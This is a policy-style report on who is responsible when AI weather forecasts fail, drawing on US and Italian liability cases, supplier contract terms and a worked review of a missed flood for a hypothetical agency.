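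In a pilot of an AI system that recommends actions during disasters, city employees asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. The project began logging the time, model version and data sources of every recommendation. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) reports that this raised staff trust to an average rating of 4.4 out of 5. Such logs help investigators reconstruct what happened, but they do not establish who is responsible.

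The table below shows who is responsible for failed Tavra forecasts. The last column assumes that the country's law lets people claim compensation from public bodies and does not make employees pay it for honest mistakes.

| Who | Does | Approves | Explains | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Provides staff, money and an independent reviewer | The budget and the level of automation | The service's part in a failure, to the public, within 24 hours | The agency pays for its own faults |
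| Head of forecasting (the accountable official) | Reviews monitoring results and orders suspensions | The model, its limits and the SOP | Why the service approved the model, in the published review | The agency pays |
| Model team | Runs, checks and archives the system | Nothing; it recommends | Technical causes, to the reviewer | The agency pays |
| Duty forecaster | Decides whether to warn and keeps the log | Each warning | The decision, to the reviewer but not the press | The agency pays |
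| Supplier | Provides the model and notice of changes | Its own releases | Faults in its product, to the agency in writing | What the contract or the law requires |
| Civil protection authority | Opens shelters and moves people | Evacuations | The response on the ground, to the public | The authority pays for its own faults |

The model team has no approval role because its members would be judging their own work. Every role also needs a named deputy, since a flood can happen while the head of forecasting is on holiday.

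At the US National Weather Service, a "Deciding Official" accepts or rejects any substantial change to a significant public service (*Managing the Provision of Environmental Information*, 2023). A new scientific method counts as a substantial change if the agency expects it to alter important characteristics of the information, but a modest improvement in the science does not. Replacing a physics-based model with an AI one would probably qualify, while a routine upgrade of the AI model might not. Retraining can change how the model behaves in storms, so an agency that borrows this definition should count it as a substantial change.

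### A broken buoy and the limits of US liability

Courts have heard cases about failed forecasts for decades, but none appears to have ruled yet on a missed warning involving an AI weather model. Agencies therefore have to reason from the older cases.

On 21 November 1980 two lobster boats left Hyannis, Massachusetts, after the National Weather Service had forecast good weather. The next day a storm developed very rapidly over Georges Bank, with winds above 70 knots and seas of 30 to 40 feet. One boat sank, killing three of its crew, and a man went overboard from the other.

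The families' case rested on a weather buoy that had sent erratic wind data since September. The government's forecasting centre had therefore stopped passing those data to forecasters. Two possible replacements had broken loose and drifted away. The trial judge found the government negligent for not repairing the buoy and awarded damages.

In *Brown v. United States* (1986), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the decision. US law lets people sue the federal government for negligence but exempts "discretionary functions", which are decisions that call for policy judgment. These include deciding how many buoys, computers and forecasters to pay for. The exemption applies even when officials use their discretion badly, so the court could assume that the failure to repair the buoy was unreasonable and still rule for the government.

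The court distinguished a poor prediction from a false statement of fact. In a 1955 case, the Supreme Court held that the government could be liable after the Coast Guard let a lighthouse go dark while an official list still advertised it. The weather service had published no wind data from the broken buoy since September, so it had not misled anyone about the buoy.

Other judges have set the limits of liability differently. In 1985 another appeals court held that once the Coast Guard had marked an underwater danger with a buoy, it had to mark it properly. The First Circuit thought this rule would backfire, because an official who could afford one buoy but not three might place none.

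A later case concerned a written duty to warn. Two pilots died in a 2003 plane crash that the plane's owner and insurer blamed on severe turbulence nobody had forecast. A weather service instruction stated that an advisory "will be issued" when forecasters observe or expect such turbulence. According to *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States*, a 2009 US Department of Justice brief defending the government, the courts found that the exemption protects the decision whether to expect turbulence, because it takes judgment. They also found that sending the advisory is mandatory once a meteorologist has decided that severe turbulence is likely. The claim failed because no meteorologist had made that decision.

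### L'Aquila and Rigopiano

Italian prosecutors have charged individuals. In early 2009 a series of small earthquakes alarmed people in L'Aquila, in central Italy. On 31 March six scientists met there for an hour with Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national Civil Protection Department. The department's head had told a regional politician that the meeting's aim was to reassure people. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, De Bernardinis said there was no danger and that people would do better to drink a glass of wine than to worry. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed 309 people.

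On 22 October 2012 a judge convicted all seven defendants in the L'Aquila earthquake trial of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Imperiale and Vanclay (2019) studied more than 1,100 pages of court documents for *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* and concluded that the trial was not about whether the defendants could have predicted the earthquake. The judge held that their risk assessment was vague, ignored the town's weak buildings, and gave people false reassurance.

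An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed both decisions on 20 November 2015. It gave these reasons:

- The scientists' task was to provide scientific advice, and they had used the best knowledge available.
- The law required precaution but did not specify how to assess the risk, so the court had no standard by which to find their method negligent.
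- The Civil Protection Department, not the scientists, was responsible for what the public heard.

Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey said in Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* that the 2014 outcome seemed appropriate, but added, "We need to take responsibility for how the information is communicated." Imperiale and Vanclay are more critical, arguing that the court could acquit the scientists only because Italian regulations were so vague about risk. Detailed procedures give a court a standard for judging an agency's staff, and they protect forecasters who followed them.

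A civil appeal court, however, later cleared the government over the deaths of seven students because it found no firm proof that the reassurances had influenced them. The families received nothing and had to pay almost €14,000 in costs (L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake*). In another civil case, a court held some of the victims 30% responsible for their own deaths (L'Unione Sarda's *Earthquake in L'Aquila, the shock sentence*).

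More recent rulings concern an avalanche that killed 29 people at the Hotel Rigopiano, also in Abruzzo, in 2017. In a 2025 judgment, the Court of Cassation held that judges must assess fault from what people could have known beforehand. The mere possibility of an event does not establish fault without recognisable warning signs, according to QuotidianoPiù (2025). In February 2026 an appeal court ordered three former regional officials to pay damages to 77 relatives because the region had never made an avalanche map. L'Indipendente's *Disastro di Rigopiano* (2026) put the relatives' planned civil claims at more than €30 million. The officials had left out preparatory work rather than made a bad forecast, and the equivalent for an AI model would be a test that nobody carried out.

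### What an automated output could change

The legal position in the US would probably change little if forecasters weighed AI guidance against other models. Choosing which models to run is much like choosing how many buoys to maintain, and the forecaster still exercises judgment. After the L'Aquila appeal, the Californian broadcaster KQED reported that the policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr. thought the precedents protecting meteorologists were also strong for scientific forecasting in general (KQED).

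The exemption is less certain to cover automatic warnings. Suppose software must alert residents whenever the forecast passes 110 mm. In choosing 110 mm, the agency trades off missed floods against false alarms, which US courts have treated as a policy decision. But if the forecast reaches 130 mm and a full disk stops the message, nobody has exercised judgment, so the exemption would be much harder to claim. This resembles the failure to issue the mandatory turbulence advisory, except that the system has already identified the hazard and the log shows the exact minute it did so.

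AI can also make it harder to tell a prediction from a fact. Some systems estimate a broken instrument's reading from nearby instruments. If an agency published an estimated river level as a measurement, and a boat captain relied on it, the case would resemble the dark lighthouse more than the broken buoy. Labelling estimated values takes almost no effort and removes most of this risk.

Detailed procedures have a similar legal effect. The Tavra SOP requires the forecaster to issue a warning when both the AI model and the existing guidance show heavy rain. Under the American test, a policy that prescribes a specific action leaves no discretion for the law to protect. A lawyer might therefore advise the service to write "consider issuing a warning" instead. This would be a mistake, because a tired forecaster needs a clear instruction, and warning people on the flood plain matters more than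 preserving the agency's legal defence.

In Italy, the Cassation ruling on warning signs creates a problem for agencies that use ensembles. If an agency runs 50 AI forecasts twice a day, one of them will often show a disaster. After a flood, a prosecutor could find the single forecast that showed 200 mm and call it a warning sign that officials ignored. The agency can protect its staff by deciding beforehand what share of the forecasts must show a disaster before it acts, and recording why. The L'Aquila case also shows the value of separating analysis from communication. A system that predicts the rain and writes the public message does both, so the agency has to name one person who answers for the forecast and another who answers for the wording.

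Companies that supply AI may face more claims in Europe. The EU's revised product liability directive treats an AI system as a product and its provider as the manufacturer, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A household claiming for flood damage would still have to show that the model was defective. That could be difficult if the model missed a storm but its overall performance matched its published scores.

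American law is less settled. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a paper on lawyers who filed AI-invented citations, notes that a New York trial court let product-liability claims over TikTok's algorithm proceed, and says claims against AI vendors may become viable. For now, it argues, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it and can't claim surprise, because invented citations are a foreseeable fault. A weather service would find it equally hard to claim surprise about a weakness listed in its own test results.

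### Whether the person on shift should answer for the model

The usual policy is that a human remains responsible. WMO takes this position and adds that experts must consider local vulnerabilities and turn technical information into action, which a rainfall model does not do. The policy makes sense because a person can notice that a festival has put 5,000 visitors on the flood plain, stop a strange warning before it goes out, and answer the public's questions. China has written rules for AI weather services, but Pan listed legal responsibility for AI-based warnings among the matters that still need clarification there.

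The comparison with lawyers is limited because a forecaster at 17:40 can't check tomorrow's rain the way a lawyer can check every citation before filing it. The forecaster has to judge the AI forecast from indirect evidence.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, but much of the early blame fell on the operators.

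A forecast office can easily create the same problem. If the screen shows "12:00 run complete" but the software has loaded yesterday's data, a forecaster who trusts the label will sign off on the wrong decision. The log will then show the forecaster's name but nothing about the person who left out the check on the data's date.

It is fair to hold a forecaster responsible for a failed forecast only if the forecaster had enough time and information to judge the AI's output and the authority to reject it. Whether these conditions hold depends on the level of automation.

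| | Tavra evening shift | Hourly forecasts for 400 towns | Automatic flash flood alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Half an hour | Nine seconds per town | None before the alert goes out |
| Information | Both forecasts, the age of the analysis and the written limits | Automatic flags on odd values | The same data, but afterwards |
| Authority | May ignore the model, but needs a colleague's agreement to reject a heavy-rain signal | May stop publication | May cancel the alert later |
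| Who answers for a bad output | The forecaster for the decision, the head of forecasting for the model | The head of forecasting, unless the forecaster ignored a flag | The head of forecasting |

Forecasters' authority to overrule the model also has to exist in practice. If managers reprimand forecasters for errors made by overruling the model, but not for errors made by following it, forecasters will soon stop overruling it. The agency should review both kinds of error in the same way.

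Elish's view should not excuse a forecaster who skips the gauges and satellite images to finish early, because the forecaster controls those steps and the SOP already requires them. Critics could reasonably worry about such cases, since time and information are never perfect and every careless operator could use that as an excuse. WMO's rule is sensible if it means that a named human always remains responsible, and that someone more senior is named as automation increases. *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters* (2025) goes further and includes officials who fail to provide enough money or oversight, which is why the Tavra table starts with the agency head.

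### What to agree with a supplier

Weather services have legal duties that their suppliers do not share. Global Geneva's *Forecasting Power* points out that a private company can withdraw a service or change access to it with little oversight, while a public agency must keep issuing forecasts. EUMETNET, the network of European national weather services, has the same concern. In September 2026 it asked companies how its members could use AI without becoming locked in to one vendor, and how they could manage the risk of rising prices. EUMETNET's *Request for Information* (2026) is not a tender and sets no terms. It plans to give respondents feedback by 18 December. (The document lists Microsoft's Copilot as one of its authors, alongside two expert groups. Only the groups can answer for what it contains.)

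More detailed terms are available from Schmidt, Fink and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Practical Guidelines on Ethical Machine Learning*, which they wrote for developers of AI forecasting systems under a contract with ECMWF. Developers must write release notes that describe known effects of each change, and must keep track of versions of both the model and its training data. They should also tell the organisations that depend on them about changes in access or hardware, and keep a register of who uses which version. The guidelines bind nobody, but an agency can copy them into a contract. The Tavra service might ask for the following:

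| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 90 days' notice, with release notes and scores for the old and new versions on the same cases |
| Access for testing | Both versions available side by side for at least 30 days, and the right to publish the results |
| Logs | The input, version and time of every run, kept for five years and handed over within 24 hours of a request |
| Continuity | 12 months' notice before withdrawal, a limit on price rises, and a copy of the model held by a third party in case the supplier closes |
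| Incidents | A telephone call within one hour of finding a serious fault, and a written explanation within ten days |

The agency needs the right to publish test results because some contracts make them confidential, which would prevent the agency from using them to explain a failed forecast. An emergency security fix may not be able to wait for the 90-day notice period, so the contract can allow shorter notice if the supplier tells the agency the same day and keeps the old version available.

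Compensation is worth less than it seems. If a supplier charges $60,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees, the contract covers only 3% of a $2 million loss from a missed event. The service should therefore negotiate for notice, testing and logs, which can prevent a failure, before it negotiates over damages.

An agency also depends on companies it does not pay. EUMETNET expects many people to get their weather from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and its most immediate priority is to keep official warnings accurate when chatbots relay them. It asked providers how they would preserve the official wording, severity level, update status and source. Without an agreement, a weather service could issue a correct warning and still be blamed for a chatbot's inaccurate version.

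### Using a model whose maker accepts no liability

Many AI weather models are free, and their makers promise very little. Google provides WeatherNext forecasts "as-is", makes users responsible for how they use them, and tells people never to rely on WeatherNext alone to protect life and property. Microsoft says the code for its Aurora model is untested for non-academic purposes and that people use it at their own risk. Microsoft did not design Aurora for direct use in operational decisions without expert review.

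An agency can still use such models, but its model team would have to take on most of the supplier's duties in the responsibility table. The agency would have to write its own release notes, watch for faults that other users report, and hire someone who understands the code. Several small agencies could share one engineer. An agency that based a warning on WeatherNext alone would also be ignoring the maker's written advice, which would look bad in any later review.

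Free software is safer than a paid service in one respect, because the developer can't take back a copy that an agency has already stored. Microsoft released Aurora and its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and keep them, even if the company stops developing Aurora.

Free forecast data do not offer this protection, because the agency needs a new delivery every day. The terms can also depend on the age of the data. Under Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025), data for times more than 48 hours in the past come with an open licence, while newer data fall under separate terms. The open licence covers the data an agency would use for testing but not the forecasts it would need for a warning. An agency that wants to rely on the live data should ask for written permission first and keep a fallback that does not come from the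 same company.

### Reviewing a missed flood

The Tavra service should expect its model to miss storms. If the model catches 70% of heavy-rain events and there are eight in a season, the chance that it misses at least one is:

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%

The head of forecasting should tell district officers before launch that a missed forecast may be an ordinary forecast error or the result of a fault that someone can fix. After a miss, reviewers have to find out which it was.

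Suppose the service issues no warning at 18:00. Rain begins in the upper district at 18:40. At 22:50 the flood centre reports that the river is rising fast, and the forecaster sends a warning at 23:10. Water reaches the flood plain at 06:00, so the district officers get less than seven hours' warning instead of twelve.

#### Preserve the evidence

The on-call engineer starts that night, before any automatic clean-up deletes files:

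1. Copy the AI run, the analysis it started from, and the software container with its version number.
2. Save the other guidance, the satellite images and the gauge readings as they stood at 18:00.
3. Save pictures of what the forecaster's screen showed.
4. Lock the forecaster's log and the record of messages sent, so that nobody can edit them.
5. Record a checksum for each file and give a copy to the independent reviewer.

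A rerun may differ slightly from the original, so the engineer has to keep the original output too. The reviewer should interview the forecaster within a few days and ask what the situation looked like at 18:00 before discussing what happened later.

#### Find the link that failed

The reviewer then works along the chain from the input data to the shelters.

| Link | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
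| Analysis | It arrived on time and passed the checks. A run from the next analysis, six hours newer, gave 128 mm | The air upstream was too dry in the 12:00 analysis |
| AI model | It forecast 84 mm, and three reruns gave 82 to 85 mm | It worked as tested, but the forecast was wrong |
| Existing guidance | 60 mm and 70 mm | Also wrong |
| Forecaster | The log shows every step in order | Followed the SOP |
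| SOP | Step 8 requires hourly gauge checks only in districts with a warning or a borderline total | Nobody had to look at the upper district's gauges after 18:00 |
| Delivery | The flood centre acknowledged the warning in four minutes | Worked |
| Civil protection | One shelter opened at 04:40 because only one person had a key | A separate failure with a separate owner |

The poor forecast was nobody's fault, but the procedure had a gap. Under the written limits, forecasters must give no weight to a low AI total in the upper district, because the model is unreliable there. Yet under step 8, the hourly gauge checks were stopped because of that same low total. By 20:00 the gauges had collected 38 mm, and a warning at 20:15 would have given officers almost ten hours' notice.

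The reviewer can use the logs of other shifts to test whether a good forecaster would have looked at the gauges anyway. If forecasters checked the gauges on only 4 of the last 30 similar evenings, the forecaster on duty that Thursday did what colleagues normally do. Disciplining that person would leave the next shift with the same problem. The head of forecasting approved the SOP and is therefore responsible for step 8, and the civil protection authority is responsible for the key.

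#### Publish the findings

Within 24 hours of a failed forecast, the agency head should make a statement that gives the times of the forecasts and warnings and says what the service does not yet know. The statement should not offer a cause or reassurance at this stage. In 2009, Bernardo De Bernardinis of Italy's Civil Protection Department reassured the public in L'Aquila about earthquake risk before the scientists had met to assess it.

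The full review follows within 60 days. It identifies people by role instead of by name and includes the forecasts so that others can check the findings. Lawyers may advise against publishing it because claimants could use it. In the buoy case, the First Circuit called it highly reasonable for the government not to announce changes in its forecasting system, but the court was discussing routine notices, not explanations of deaths. Publishing the review after a flood would also let other services that use the same model learn from the failure.

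#### Change the limits

The service amends step 8 so that forecasters check the upper district's gauges every hour during the rainy season, whatever the AI model shows. It first tests the rule on logs and gauge data from past storms, because extra checks leave less time for other districts. The event does not count towards withdrawing the model, since the existing guidance missed it too. The civil protection authority gives a second person the key.

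The US National Weather Service publishes reviews called service assessments after major events. Its assessment of Hurricane Sandy appeared in May 2013, less than seven months after the storm struck New Jersey. The track forecasts had been good, and much of the trouble came from a rule about warnings. Forecasters expected Sandy to lose its tropical structure before landfall, so under that rule the National Hurricane Center did not issue hurricane warnings for the coast in its path. Local offices issued other wind and flood warnings instead, which confused people. The agency then changed its policy so that hurricane warnings can stay in force after a storm loses its tropical structure.

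As on the Tavra, the staff had followed a procedure that did not fit the storm. But the Tavra service's findings are easier to believe because it has an outside reviewer, while the National Weather Service was assessing its own work.
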